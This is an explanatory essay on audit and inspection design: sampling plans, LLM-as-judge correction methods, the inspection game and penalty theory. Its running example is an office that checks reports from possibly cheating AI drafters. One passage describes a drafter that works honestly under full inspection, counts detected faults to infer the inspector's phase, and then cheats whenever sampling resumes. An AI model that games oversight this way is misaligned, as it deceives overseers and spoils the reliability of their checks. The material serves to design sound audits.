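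Returning to full inspection after every fault makes the inspector's workload erratic. In 1951 Dodge and Torrey proposed returning to full inspection only if a second fault turns up soon after the first. That rule gave too little protection against a sudden decline in quality, so they added a check of the next four items after any fault.

### Switching rules for lots

Purchasing standards apply the same idea to whole lots. The international standard ISO 2859-1 descends from a US military standard, which the International Organization for Standardization adopted in 1974 with minor changes, according to NIST, the US standards institute. Both have three levels of inspection. Compared with normal inspection, tightened inspection makes a lot harder to accept, and reduced inspection uses smaller samples. The rules for moving between levels appear in two charts, SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO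 2859-1)* and SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)*:

| Change of level | ISO 2859-1 | MIL-STD-105E |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 failed lots among 5 or fewer in a row | 2 failed lots among 5 in a row |
| Tightened to normal | 5 good lots in a row | 5 good lots in a row |
| Normal to reduced | Switching score (a running tally of good results) of at least 30 | 10 good lots in a row |
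| Reduced to normal | 1 failed lot | 1 failed lot |
| End of sampling inspection | 5 failed lots during tightened inspection | 5 lots in a row on tightened inspection |

These rules and Dodge's plan are among the oldest that explicitly tie the amount of inspection to the violations it finds. A supplier loses reduced inspection after one failed lot but needs a long good record to earn it back. This asymmetry makes sense if, as in Lijo's model, trusting a drafter too much does more harm than trusting it too little. *MIL-STD-1916*, a later military standard, adds that tightened inspection may end only after someone has corrected the cause of the faults.

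The current edition of ISO's international standard, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), also allows skip-lot inspection, in which the inspector skips randomly chosen lots from a supplier with a consistently good record. ISO intends the scheme for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process. A new version of a language model is arguably a new process, so an office that followed this logic would return to normal inspection after every update.

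### Why audits of suspicious items mislead

So far the clerk has picked reports at random, which is a poor way to find faults. Suppose an automatic filter marks 200 of the 1,000 reports as suspicious. Of these, 30 are faulty, compared with 10 of the other 800, so the overall error rate is 4%. If the clerk checks 100 of the suspicious reports, she will find about 15 faults, compared with about four in 100 random reports. But 15% is a poor estimate of the error rate for the whole pile, and checking only suspicious reports cannot reveal any kind of fault that the filter misses.

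In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) found a similar mismatch at the IRS, the US tax authority. In 2014 it audited people with low incomes at a higher rate than nearly everyone else. But its random audits from 2010 to 2014 showed that people with the highest incomes misreported most often and by the largest average amount. Audit rates were therefore a misleading guide to who misreports.

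The office can correct for this kind of selection if it knows each report's audit probability p and no report has a probability of zero. It counts each fault it finds as 1/p faults. If the clerk checks 100 of the 200 suspicious reports and 40 of the 800 ordinary ones, each fault in the first group counts as two and each fault in the second as 20. The expected total is 15 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 40, the true number of faults. But the clerk will usually find zero or one fault among the 40 ordinary reports, and one fault there raises the estimated error rate by two percentage points.

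The IRS largely avoids the problem by running about 15,000 random audits a year to estimate unpaid tax and separately auditing a much larger number of suspicious returns. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a single set of audits could serve both purposes. The study treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and used each selection method to choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns a year.

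One method always picked the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, and another replaced about a tenth of these picks with random ones. Both estimated total underpayment by applying their prediction model to every return. A third method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, grouped the returns by predicted risk and drew more often from the riskier groups. It always drew at random and with known probabilities, so it could weight the results as described above.

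| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| The same with some random picks | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Random picks only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

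The first three methods differ in revenue by less than the statistical uncertainty, so an accurate estimate need not cost much revenue. Henderson and colleagues prefer Adaptive Bin Sampling because many public agencies need estimates with a guarantee against bias. But its estimates vary so widely that its typical error in a single year, including both bias and spread, is about 31%, compared with about 19% for the first method and 10% for the second. Averaging over several years reduces this spread but would not remove a bias. An office that needs a usable figure this month might reasonably choose the second method and set aside a tenth of its checks for randomly chosen reports. The experiment used old tax returns, so it could not show how taxpayers would react to a different audit policy.

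### Correcting a cheap check with a few expensive ones

Expensive audits provide more information if a cheap check has already covered every report. The office could have a language model judge each report as sound or faulty for a few cents. The share it flags is not the error rate, because this judge misses some faults and raises false alarms. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small random sample of strong checks to measure the average error of the cheap ones, and then subtract it:

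estimated q = (share flagged among all N reports) − (share flagged in the sample of n − share truly faulty in the sample).

Suppose the judge flags 600 of 10,000 reports, or 6%. The clerk checks a random 200 and finds eight faulty, or 4%. The judge had flagged ten of these 200, or 5%, made up of seven faulty reports and three sound ones. It therefore overstates the error rate by one point, and the corrected estimate is 5%. The 95% margin of error is

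1.96 × √(s²/n + r(1 − r)/N),

where r is the share of all reports flagged, and s² is the variance of the judge's error (+1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise). This comes to 2.0 points, compared with 2.7 for the clerk's sample alone. Without the judge, the clerk would need about 365 checks to reach the same precision.

The judge helps only if its disagreements with the clerk are fewer than the faulty reports, because s² is close to the share of disagreements and the variance of the clerk's results is close to q. This is hard to achieve when faults are rare. If the judge had raised ten false alarms and missed two faults, the margin would be 3.4 points, wider than without the judge. A later refinement, PPI++, weights the judge's verdicts to make the interval as narrow as possible. In this case the weight is about 0.36 and the margin is 2.4 points.

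*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested such corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick a winner. For three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, two language models acted as judges, guessing which answer the person had preferred. The correction methods saw a random 10% of the human votes. Over 1,000 random splits, 90% intervals based on the judges' raw verdicts never contained the true result in several cases. PPI++ intervals contained it close to 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, an older correction from epidemiology that divides by a measure of the judge's accuracy, produced intervals 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be of practical use. However, the standard formula applied to the 41 to 49 human votes alone gives intervals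 about 23 to 26 points wide, so these judges seem to have added nothing.

*The RAT* (2026) studied systems that look up documents before answering. Adding 5,000 verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, to 200 human labels narrowed an interval from 9.4 to 8.0 points. Adding about 76 human labels instead would have narrowed it as much, if the width shrinks with the square root of their number. The gain was small because the judge raised too many false alarms. A better judge would save more human work, but the office can find out how good its judge is only by paying for some strong checks.

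It also has to repeat those checks when the drafter changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging one model's answers and only 0.09 when judging another's. In the same subject, applying one Rogan–Gladen correction to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

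### Drift, clusters and an inspectee who knows the plan

These methods assume that the sampled reports represent the ones the office wants to know about. Dodge's calculations also assume that every item has the same chance of being faulty, independently of the others. Real drafters violate these assumptions in several ways.

Error rates drift over time. If the office spreads its 74 audits over ten weeks and finds no errors, the result puts an upper limit on the average error rate for that period, but only seven or eight of the audits come from the latest week. If the rate jumped to 10% that week, seven audits would find no errors 48% of the time. Old audits provide even less evidence about a model that the developer has since updated.

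Faults can also come in clusters, as when the corrupted source file spoils a whole batch. If each batch has ten reports, a clerk who checks 74 consecutive reports has covered only about eight source files. If all eight are clean, the clerk can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 31% of files are corrupted. Picking single reports at random from the whole pile largely avoids this problem, but Dodge's plan relies on consecutive reports.

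An inspectee who knows the plan can do the most damage. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits outgoing faults when the process isn't steady, but the limit is different. Hryniewicz gives it as (1 − f)/(1 + i × f), which is 10.7% for the office's plan, seven times the limit for a steady drafter. A dishonest drafter can reach this limit by working honestly while the clerk checks everything and cheating on every report once sampling begins. The clerk then checks one report in ten, so on average nine bad reports go out before the clerk catches one. The drafter then writes 74 honest reports and starts again, so nine reports in every 84 go out faulty.

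Critics call this limit hardly realistic because it requires an "evil demon" who always knows which phase the inspector is in. They are right about a machine, but a supplier who hears about every fault the clerk finds can work out the phase by counting. Random audits of finished work avoid this problem because the drafter can't tell in advance which reports the clerk will pick. However, these audits show only how much the drafter cheats at the current audit rate.

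## What happens when the inspected party can cheat and the inspector decides case by case?

A drafter who can cheat cares how often the office audits, and the office cares how often drafters cheat. In the inspection game, which models this situation, the drafter either does the work or cheats on each report, and the office either audits it or doesn't. Neither knows the other's choice in advance, and the office has made no commitment about auditing.

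The table shows what each party gains or loses on one report. It assumes that an audit always reveals cheating, that the office can then repair the report for free, and that the office does not receive the penalty.

| | Office audits | Office does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter does the work | Drafter $0, office −$20 | Drafter $0, office $0 |
| Drafter cheats | Drafter −$450, office −$20 | Drafter +$50, office −$500 |

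If the office always audits, the drafter does the work. The office then pays $20 a report to find nothing, so it would do better to stop. Once it stops, the drafter gains $50 by cheating. The office then saves $480 by auditing again. In every cell of the table, one party would do better by switching, so the game has no equilibrium in which both parties act predictably.

It does have a mixed equilibrium. A party will randomise only if its two options are equally good, since otherwise it would always take the better one. The office's audit probability must therefore leave the drafter indifferent between working, which brings in nothing, and cheating:

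(1 − p) × g − p × F = 0, so p* = g/(g + F) = 50/500 = 10%.

In the same way, the drafter's violation rate must leave the office indifferent between paying c for an audit and risking the loss:

c = q × L, so q* = c/L = 20/500 = 4%.

This is the same as the break-even error rate, but here it is a prediction of how often drafters will cheat. In a week with 1,000 reports, they cheat on 40. The office audits 100 reports for $2,000 and catches four of the cheats, and the other 36 cost it $18,000. Its total cost is $20,000, the same as it would pay to audit every report. The drafters also break even, since their 36 successful cheats earn them $1,800 and the four penalties cost them $1,800.

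### Changing one number at a time

Each row below changes one number and leaves the others at their original values.

| Change | Audit rate | Violation rate | Escaped violations per 1,000 reports | Office's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4% | 36 | $20,000 |
| Penalty F rises from $450 to $950 | 5% | 4% | 38 | $20,000 |
| Gain g rises from $50 to $100 | 18.2% | 4% | 32.7 | $20,000 |
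| Audit cost c falls from $20 to $10 | 10% | 2% | 18 | $10,000 |
| Loss L rises from $500 to $1,000 | 10% | 2% | 18 | $20,000 |
| Detection d falls from 100% to 75% | 13.3% | 5.3% | 48 | $26,667 |

The higher penalty halves the audit rate but doesn't change the violation rate. Suppose the office goes on auditing 10% of reports after the increase. Cheating now loses the drafter $50 on average, so drafters stop. The office then finds nothing and cuts back its audits, and once the audit rate falls below 5%, cheating pays again. Violations rise to 4%, where the office no longer saves anything by cutting audits further. Slightly more violations go undetected than before, because drafters cheat at the same rate and the office audits half as many reports.

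A cheaper audit lowers the violation rate but eventually leaves the audit rate unchanged. At a violation rate of 4%, a $10 audit prevents an average loss of $20, so the office audits more and drafters respond by cheating less. Once violations fall to 2%, an audit prevents an average loss of $10, which only covers its cost. The audit rate then returns to 10%, because the drafter's gain and penalty haven't changed.

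So the drafter's gain and penalty determine how often the office audits, and the office's cost and loss determine how often the drafter cheats. Each party's own payoffs determine when it would switch, and the other party's behaviour has to settle at that point. (Detection affects both rates because it enters both parties' payoffs.)

False alarms leave both sides worse off. Suppose the clerk wrongly accuses the drafter in 5% of audits of honest work, and each false accusation costs the drafter $450 and the office $200. Audits then cost the office more and honest work carries some risk for the drafter, so the violation rate rises to 5.9% and the audit rate to 10.5%. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an arms-control model in which false alarms are the only drawback of inspecting. If there were none, the inspector would lose nothing by inspecting every time, and a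 state would obey the treaty if inspections were likely enough to expose a violation. False alarms bring back the mixed equilibrium, in which the state sometimes violates the treaty.

Fewer honest errors can lead to more cheating. Suppose 1% of honestly drafted reports are faulty, and the office can tell these from cheating and penalizes only the cheats. The office loses $500 either way, so it is indifferent about auditing when 4% of all reports are faulty, and drafters can cheat on about 3%. If the honest error rate falls to 0.5%, cheating rises to about 3.5%. If the honest error rate goes above 4%, the office audits everything because of those errors alone, and cheating stops. By this logic, a company that sells the output of a reliable AI model could cut corners more often than one whose model makes many mistakes.

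### Two ways in which inspection responds to violations

The claim that inspectors respond to violations can describe either the office's best response or the equilibrium. The best response follows Deming's all-or-none rule, so the office audits nothing when the violation rate is below 4% and everything when it is above.

The equilibrium audit rate does not depend on L or c. Suppose one office handles marketing copy, where a faulty report costs $500, and another handles medical letters, where it costs $5,000. If the drafters' gain and penalty are the same in both offices, both audit 10% of reports, but the violation rate is 4% in the first office and 0.4% in the second.

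A researcher who compared many such offices would find no relation between auditing and cheating, because differences in losses change the violation rate but not the audit rate, while differences in penalties change the audit rate but not the violation rate. The researcher might wrongly conclude that audits do not deter anyone. Drafters in every office would stop cheating if the audit rate stayed above its equilibrium value, but the office in this game cannot commit to keeping it there.

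### Tsebelis's claim about penalties and crime

The political scientist George Tsebelis applied this result to criminal law. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis 1989) compares a person without an umbrella deciding whether to go out with a driver in a hurry deciding whether to speed. The chance of rain doesn't depend on what people do about it, so the first person only has to weigh probabilities. The police, however, can adjust their patrols to the amount of speeding. Tsebelis coined the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis 1990) uses the game to challenge the usual proposals for reducing crime, including higher penalties.

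Tsebelis challenged the economic theory of crime that began with Becker. Spengler, who later extended the inspection game to cover corruption, describes the disagreement. Becker had shown that a maximum penalty and minimal effort at detection deter crime best. Tsebelis replied that this holds only if offenders face a fixed chance of detection, as they would in a problem of individual decision-making.

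In the office example, each argument is valid under its own assumptions. If a drafter faces a fixed audit rate of 10%, any penalty above $450 makes cheating unprofitable. If the office can cut back on audits when it finds little, a higher penalty leads it to audit less. The dispute is largely about whether inspectors adjust in this way, and how fast. A police force whose budget and patrol routes stay the same for years is closer to Becker's model than a clerk who decides whether to audit each report.

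### Replies to Tsebelis

Tsebelis's result depends on the penalty affecting only the offender. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) concluded that the result holds in some cases but not others, and public transport is a simple exception. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks, the transport company keeps the fines, so a higher fine also gives it more reason to check. With a fare f, a fine b and a cost e for each check, the company checks a share f/b of passengers, and a share e/b travel without paying. Doubling the fine halves both shares. If the office in the running example collected the $450 penalty itself, catching a cheat would be worth $950 to it, and the violation rate would be 20/950, or 2.1%. Raising the penalty to $950 would lower the violation rate to 1.4%.

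Avenhaus compared this model with ticket checks in Munich, where the share of passengers checked came close to f/b. At the predicted rate of fare dodging, the fines should have just covered the cost of the checks. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggested that regular fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors and got away before the check, and that the checks took too little account of differences in when and how often people travel. He also found that including passengers who had left their monthly tickets at home made no significant difference.

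Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, questioned the payoffs more broadly. He split them into components and rebuilt the game using empirical findings. In the revised game, the severity of punishment may affect how often people offend.

Other critics objected that real inspectors and offenders meet more than once. In an exchange published by Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), William Bianco argued for a repeated game, while Peter Ordeshook argued that two players were not enough and that Tsebelis had made technical errors. In a repeated game, the two sides can sustain a deal in which the inspectee behaves as long as the inspector does not inspect. Higher penalties make this deal easier to sustain, so they can reduce crime after all. Tsebelis thought such deals unrealistic. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*,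 agree, and consider them plausible only in small towns with few police officers and inhabitants.

An office that deals with the same drafter every week could agree to stop auditing if the drafter stops cheating. The deal would save the office $20 a report, but the drafter would gain nothing, because the drafter already breaks even on average in the mixed equilibrium. The office would have to share its saving to give the drafter a reason to keep the deal. It would also need some way to learn about cheating without audits, such as complaints from customers.

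If the office could announce its audit rate before drafters decided whether to cheat, and they believed it, a rate just above 10% would make them all work honestly.

Another problem is that the mixed equilibrium gives each side, on average, only what it could guarantee itself with less risk. The office can guarantee a cost of $20 a report by auditing everything, and the drafter can guarantee a result of $0 by always working. In the mixed equilibrium, the office audits a tenth of the reports, and if 10% of drafters cheat instead of 4%, it loses $47 a report. A cautious office might therefore audit everything, and a cautious drafter might always work. These choices aren't stable either, because an office that never finds a fault will be tempted to stop auditing and save the $20.

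### What people do in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker describe the field evidence as inconsistent, with some studies finding that harsher punishment reduces crime and others finding no effect. Police activity may also change at the same time as the punishment. In an experiment, researchers can change the penalty and hold everything else constant.

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports an experiment on this with 196 participants, and Rauhut and Junker describe the design in detail. The participants first earned money in a knowledge quiz. Half then became inspectees, who could steal from each other, and half became inspectors. In each of 30 rounds, a computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors, with one inspector for each inspectee. A theft brought the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost the inspector 5 points and earned 10 if it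 exposed a theft. Thieves who were caught paid either 6 or 25 points, which left them 1 or 20 points worse off than if they had not stolen.

The penalty changed after 15 rounds, from low to high in one version and from high to low in the other. In equilibrium, inspectees should steal 50% of the time (5/10) whatever the penalty, and inspectors should inspect 83% of the time (5/6) when the penalty is low and 20% (5/25) when it is high. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the 15 rounds.

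| | Equilibrium | Observed, low penalty first | Observed, high penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The higher penalty reduced inspections, as Tsebelis's argument predicts, but it also reduced theft, as Becker's does. *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game* (Rauhut, 2006) analyzes the same experiment statistically and estimates that theft fell by 21 percentage points and inspections by 15. The equilibrium prediction was that theft would not change and inspections would fall by 63 points.

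Both sides passed up money. When the penalty was low, inspectors checked so rarely that stealing paid on average, yet inspectees often didn't steal. Inspectors also skipped inspections about half the time, although theft was common enough for inspections to pay. When the penalty was high, stealing lost money on average, but inspectees still stole in a third to a half of cases.

The inspectors may have reacted so weakly partly because they had little money at stake, and so little reason to think hard about their choices. A point was worth 10 cents to an inspectee but only 2 cents to an inspector. When 60% of inspectees stole, an inspector who always inspected earned only about 2 cents a round more than one who never did, while the higher penalty cost a thief an additional €1.90. A professional auditor would usually have more at stake.

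Rauhut and Junker offer a different explanation. They simulated players who learned from experience and whose decisions were partly random. With no randomness, theft and inspection averaged close to their equilibrium rates. With about 50% randomness in each decision, the simulation came close to the human results. They conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfect strategists. Perfect strategists would have inspected less when the penalty rose, and theft would have returned to 50%.

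That conclusion fits the data, but it is hard to generalize because the experiment's predicted theft rate of 50% is also what people would produce by tossing a coin. In the office, the predicted violation rate is 4%, so drafters who chose partly at random would cheat much more often than predicted.

A later experiment changed the inspectors' incentives instead of the penalty. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, found that stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft among 200 participants, as the equilibrium predicts. But they also increased inspections, which should have stayed the same. In both experiments, people responded to their own incentives as well as to their opponents'. For the office, this suggests that a higher penalty will deter some cheating even if the clerks are free to check less often, and that a cheaper check will increase checking as well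 as reduce violations.

### Why learners may cycle instead of settling

People who learn by trial and error may not find the equilibrium. Suppose every drafter and the office choose their best response to what the other side did the week before. In the first week, nobody cheats or audits. In the second, the drafters have seen no audits, so they all cheat, while the office has seen no cheating, so it doesn't audit and loses $500,000. In the third, the office audits everything, but the drafters still cheat because they haven't yet seen an audit. In the fourth, the drafters work honestly, and the office audits everything again and finds no cheating. It then stops auditing, and the cycle restarts. This costs the office an average of $135,000 a week, compared with $20,000 in the mixed equilibrium.

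Slower learning makes the swings more gradual but does not necessarily end them. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, study large populations in which people copy others who do better. In the office's notation, and leaving aside constants that set the speed, their equations for the violation rate q and the audit rate p are

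dq/dt = q(1 − q) × [g − p(g + F)]

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × [qL − c].

The first bracket is what a drafter gains on average by cheating, so cheating spreads when the audit rate is below 10% and declines when it is above. The second is what the office gains on average from an audit, so auditing spreads when the violation rate is above 4% and declines when it is below. When both rates are low, cheating grows. Once cheating passes 4%, auditing grows too, and once auditing passes 10%, cheating begins to fall. Auditing declines only after cheating falls back below 4%. In these equations, the two rates repeat the same loop forever.

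Over a full loop, the violation rate still averages 4%. If we divide the second equation by p(1 − p), its left-hand side becomes the rate of change of ln(p/(1 − p)). That logarithm returns to its starting value at the end of each loop, so qL − c must average zero and q must average c/L. The same argument gives an average audit rate of 10%. A penalty therefore can't change the average violation rate here either, but it can change the size of the swings. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's example, which starts with half the citizens committing crimes and half the inspectors inspecting, a very high penalty drives the peak crime rate close to 100%. An office that measured violations for only a few weeks could be measuring any part of such a swing.

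Rauhut and Junker's simulated learners also circled around the equilibrium, although they used a different rule, in which each player responds to the average of everything it has seen so far. Their swings were largest when decisions had no randomness and shrank quickly as randomness increased. Cycles could occur when both parties are AI models in training, since training also adjusts behaviour step by step.

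In small populations, chance can break the cycle. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who only copied each other, and ran each setting 100,000 times. Eventually, either crime or honesty died out by chance. Crime nearly always died out if the penalty was very high, because each swing left so few criminals that chance could eliminate the rest. It also died out if the penalty was barely larger than the gain. Almost all inspectors were inspecting when inspection peaked, and once the few who weren't had disappeared by chance, crime could no longer be profitable. Crime was most likely to take over at penalties in between.

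With very few inspectors, the outcome depended on how common crime was at the start. If crime began below the break-even rate, inspectors stopped inspecting before it had grown, and everyone ended up committing crimes.

Ishikawa and Fontanari present these results as a solution to Tsebelis's paradox, because the size of the penalty matters again. But a strategy that has died out in their simulation can never return, since nobody is left to copy it. In a real office, a single drafter who thought of cheating could start the cycle again, so a high penalty might only lengthen the periods without cheating.

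## What does announcing an audit rate in advance achieve, and can heavy penalties replace frequent audits?

Suppose the office announces that it will audit 11% of reports, chosen at random, and the drafters believe it. A drafter who cheats has an 89% chance of gaining $50 and an 11% chance of losing $450, an average loss of $5. Working honestly avoids that loss, so everyone does. In a week with 1,000 reports, the office pays for 110 audits, or $2.20 a report, and loses nothing to cheating. Without the announcement, it loses $20 a report in the mixed equilibrium.

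Any rate above g/(g + F), or 10%, has this effect, so the office can bring its cost as close to $2 a report as it likes. It audits about as often as before, but saves money because the 36 undetected violations a week, which cost it $18,000, no longer happen. The drafters lose nothing, since they only broke even by cheating.

Game theorists call this arrangement inspector leadership. Von Stengel traces it to Maschler and proves a general version for games with two options on each side, in which the inspector announces the equilibrium rate. At 10%, a drafter is indifferent between working and cheating, so predicting that all drafters work requires a further assumption. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee would do what suits the inspector. Without that assumption, he noted, the inspector could announce a slightly higher rate and get almost the same result. The inspector is the natural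 party to make the announcement, because an inspectee who is obliged to obey the rules can hardly announce a plan to break them.

Announcing an audit rate doesn't always benefit the inspector. Von Stengel's proof requires that, at the critical audit rate, the inspector does better when the inspectee complies. This condition fails in Avenhaus's model of ticket checks, where the transport company keeps the fines. At the critical rate, a fare dodger pays as much in fines, on average, as an honest passenger pays in fares, so the company gains nothing from making passengers honest. The office does gain when the drafter complies, because cheating costs the office $500 and brings the drafter only $50.

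Setting the rate slightly too low is very expensive. If the office announces 9%, cheating brings a drafter $5 on average, so in theory all of them cheat and the office loses about $457 a report. Announcing one percentage point too much costs 20 cents a report. Since the office can only guess what a drafter gains by cheating, it should leave a margin. With a penalty of $450, the announced rate deters the following gains:

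| Announced audit rate | Largest gain it deters | Cost of audits per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $24 | $1,000 |
| 10% | $50 | $2,000 |
| 15% | $79 | $3,000 |
| 20% | $113 | $4,000 |
| 30% | $193 | $6,000 |

Suppose 5% of the drafters would gain $100 by cheating, and the rest would gain $50. An audit rate just above 10% deters only the second group, and cheating by the first group costs the office an average of $22.50 per report across all reports. A rate of 18.2% deters both groups and adds only $1.64 per report to the cost of audits.

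### Keeping the promise

Once everyone complies, the audits find only honest mistakes. If 1% of reports contain one, a $20 audit prevents an average loss of $5, and the office is tempted to stop. Stopping saves money until the drafters notice, and how soon they notice depends on what the office tells them. If it tells drafters about every audit of their reports, including those that find nothing, a drafter can use the formula for random audits in reverse to put a limit on the audit rate. After 29 reports in a row without an audit, the drafter can be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%. At 20 reports a week, that takes less than two weeks.

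If the office doesn't tell drafters about clean audits, they may take months to notice that audits have stopped. A manager who has to meet this quarter's budget could save up to $26,000 in 13 weeks by stopping the audits, and leave a successor with drafters who no longer believe announcements. Telling drafters about clean audits therefore makes the promised audit rate easier to believe as well as easier to check.

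The office can also give up control over which reports it audits. Von Stengel describes an inspector who uses a "roulette wheel", or some other device with a verifiable probability, to decide whether to inspect. For example, the office could number its reports and audit those whose numbers end in a digit drawn in a public lottery. This selects 10% of them, and anyone can check afterwards whether the office audited the right ones. The draw would have to take place after the reports have come in, because otherwise the drafters would know which ones would not be audited.

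Arms-control agreements put the inspection rules in writing. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies inspections over time in which the inspector tells the inspectee the procedures beforehand. Under assumptions that Avenhaus and Okada consider reasonable, the inspectee then complies, even though the inspections may raise false alarms.

Another remedy is to delegate auditing to someone who does not benefit from skipping audits. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, consider a government that can make binding promises only about totals, such as its overall audit budget, because outsiders cannot verify how it divides the budget among taxpayers. If the government divides the budget itself, it usually does worse than it would with full commitment. It can match the full-commitment result by delegating the decision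 to a manager whose pay depends only on the totals.

In the office, this could mean hiring an outside auditor to do 100 randomly selected audits a week at a fixed price. The auditor then has no reason to stop when everyone is honest. Paying only for faults found would give the auditor a reason to stop, since auditing honest drafters would earn almost nothing.

Di Porto's study of Italian audits suggests a way to measure the loss from weak commitment. It estimates tax evasion using data from non-random audits, then calculates the loss from decentralised enforcement by comparing it with a simulated commitment policy. The result depends on the model of how auditors and taxpayers respond to each other, because nobody observed the commitment policy in practice.

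### Becker's case for rare audits and large penalties

Because the critical audit rate is g/(g + F), the office can halve it by doubling g + F, the total that a drafter loses by being caught:

| Penalty F | Critical audit rate | Audits per 1,000 reports | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 50% | 500 | $10,000 |
| $450 | 10% | 100 | $2,000 |
| $950 | 5% | 50 | $1,000 |
| $4,950 | 1% | 10 | $200 |
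| $49,950 | 0.1% | 1 | $20 |

Becker argued that authorities can get the same deterrence for less money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. Police, courts and auditors cost money, while raising a fine costs little, and a paid fine transfers money from one party to another. Taken to its limit, the argument implies an audit rate close to zero and an enormous fine. Becker reached this extreme only for risk-neutral offenders, who care about the average result and not about how widely the results vary.

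Judging by the table, an office also has little reason to go that far. Raising the penalty from $450 to $4,950 saves $1,800 a week. Another tenfold increase saves only $180, because the office can never save more than it was spending on audits.

The argument that heavy penalties can replace frequent audits holds only if the audit office commits to its audit rate in advance, because an office that decides case by case would respond to a higher penalty by auditing less.

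### Limits on large penalties

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, two economists of law, examined when Becker's extreme recommendation fails. The simplest limit is wealth. If a drafter can pay no more than $2,000, the critical audit rate is 2.4%, and threatening a fine of $50,000 does not lower it. The limit matters more when gains are large. Deterring someone who can gain $5,000 and pay at most $20,000 requires an audit rate of 20%.

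Other punishments can partly replace money. The office could hold back some pay as a deposit, or dismiss drafters who cheat. If the job is worth $5,000 more to a drafter than the next best one, dismissal works like a $5,000 fine that needs no cash. Prison can deter people who have nothing to pay with, but Becker counts its expense to society as well as to the prisoner, including guards, buildings and lost earnings. That weakens the claim that severity is cheap. (For a model under training, a penalty is only a number in the reward, so its limits are of a different kind.)

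The effectiveness of large penalties can depend on people's attitudes to risk, and rare, severe penalties deter cautious people especially well. Suppose a drafter has $6,000 and their satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, a standard model of risk aversion. With a $4,950 penalty, an audit rate of 0.47% is enough to deter this drafter, instead of 1%.

A large fine also harms risk-averse people more than in proportion to its size if they have to pay it. Losing $4,950 out of $6,000 hurts such a drafter more than 11 times as much as losing $450. Polinsky and Shavell showed in 1979 that, for this reason, the best fine for risk-averse people can be well below the largest one they could pay. This objection to large fines applies only when somebody pays, either because they offend anyway or because the authorities accuse them by mistake. If the threat deters everyone and never falls on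 an innocent person, its size does no harm.

Becker showed that people who like risk, by contrast, are deterred more by a given percentage increase in the chance of conviction than by the same percentage increase in the punishment. He cited studies by Smigel and Ehrlich of seven serious crimes in American states, which found less crime where convictions were more likely and punishments were heavier. The chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, which Becker read as a sign that offenders like risk.

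The evidence for that reading is weak. These studies measured the chance of conviction by dividing convictions by recorded offences. A state that records more of its offences therefore appears to have more crime and a lower conviction rate, which exaggerates how much convictions deter crime. Offenders may also know more about how often their acquaintances get caught than about how long sentences are.

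A large penalty for a small offence can also encourage a bigger one. Suppose a drafter in a hurry can either skip a source check, which gains him $150 and does $500 of damage, or invent figures, which gains him $160 and does $5,000 of damage. If he is caught, he loses the gain and pays a penalty. With a 10% audit rate and a $950 penalty for either offence, skipping the check brings him $40 on average and inventing figures brings $49, so he invents figures. If the penalty for skipping the check is only $450, skipping it brings $90 and becomes the better choice. Economists call this effect marginal deterrence.

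The lower penalty does not stop this drafter from cheating, but it prevents $4,500 of damage. The office could instead deter both offences by auditing at a rate of about 25%, if the penalty is $450 for the first and $950 for the second. Marginal deterrence therefore matters mainly when some people will offend whatever the office does, and when offenders' limited wealth prevents the office from raising the penalty for the worse offence.

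Rare audits also make the announcement hard to check. At a rate of 0.1%, a drafter who sends in 20 reports a week can expect one audit a year. The drafter would have to send in 2,995 reports without an audit, which would take nearly three years, to be 95% confident that the office was auditing less than it promised. An office that relied on a $49,950 penalty could therefore stop auditing long before anyone noticed, so drafters have less reason to believe that it audits at all.

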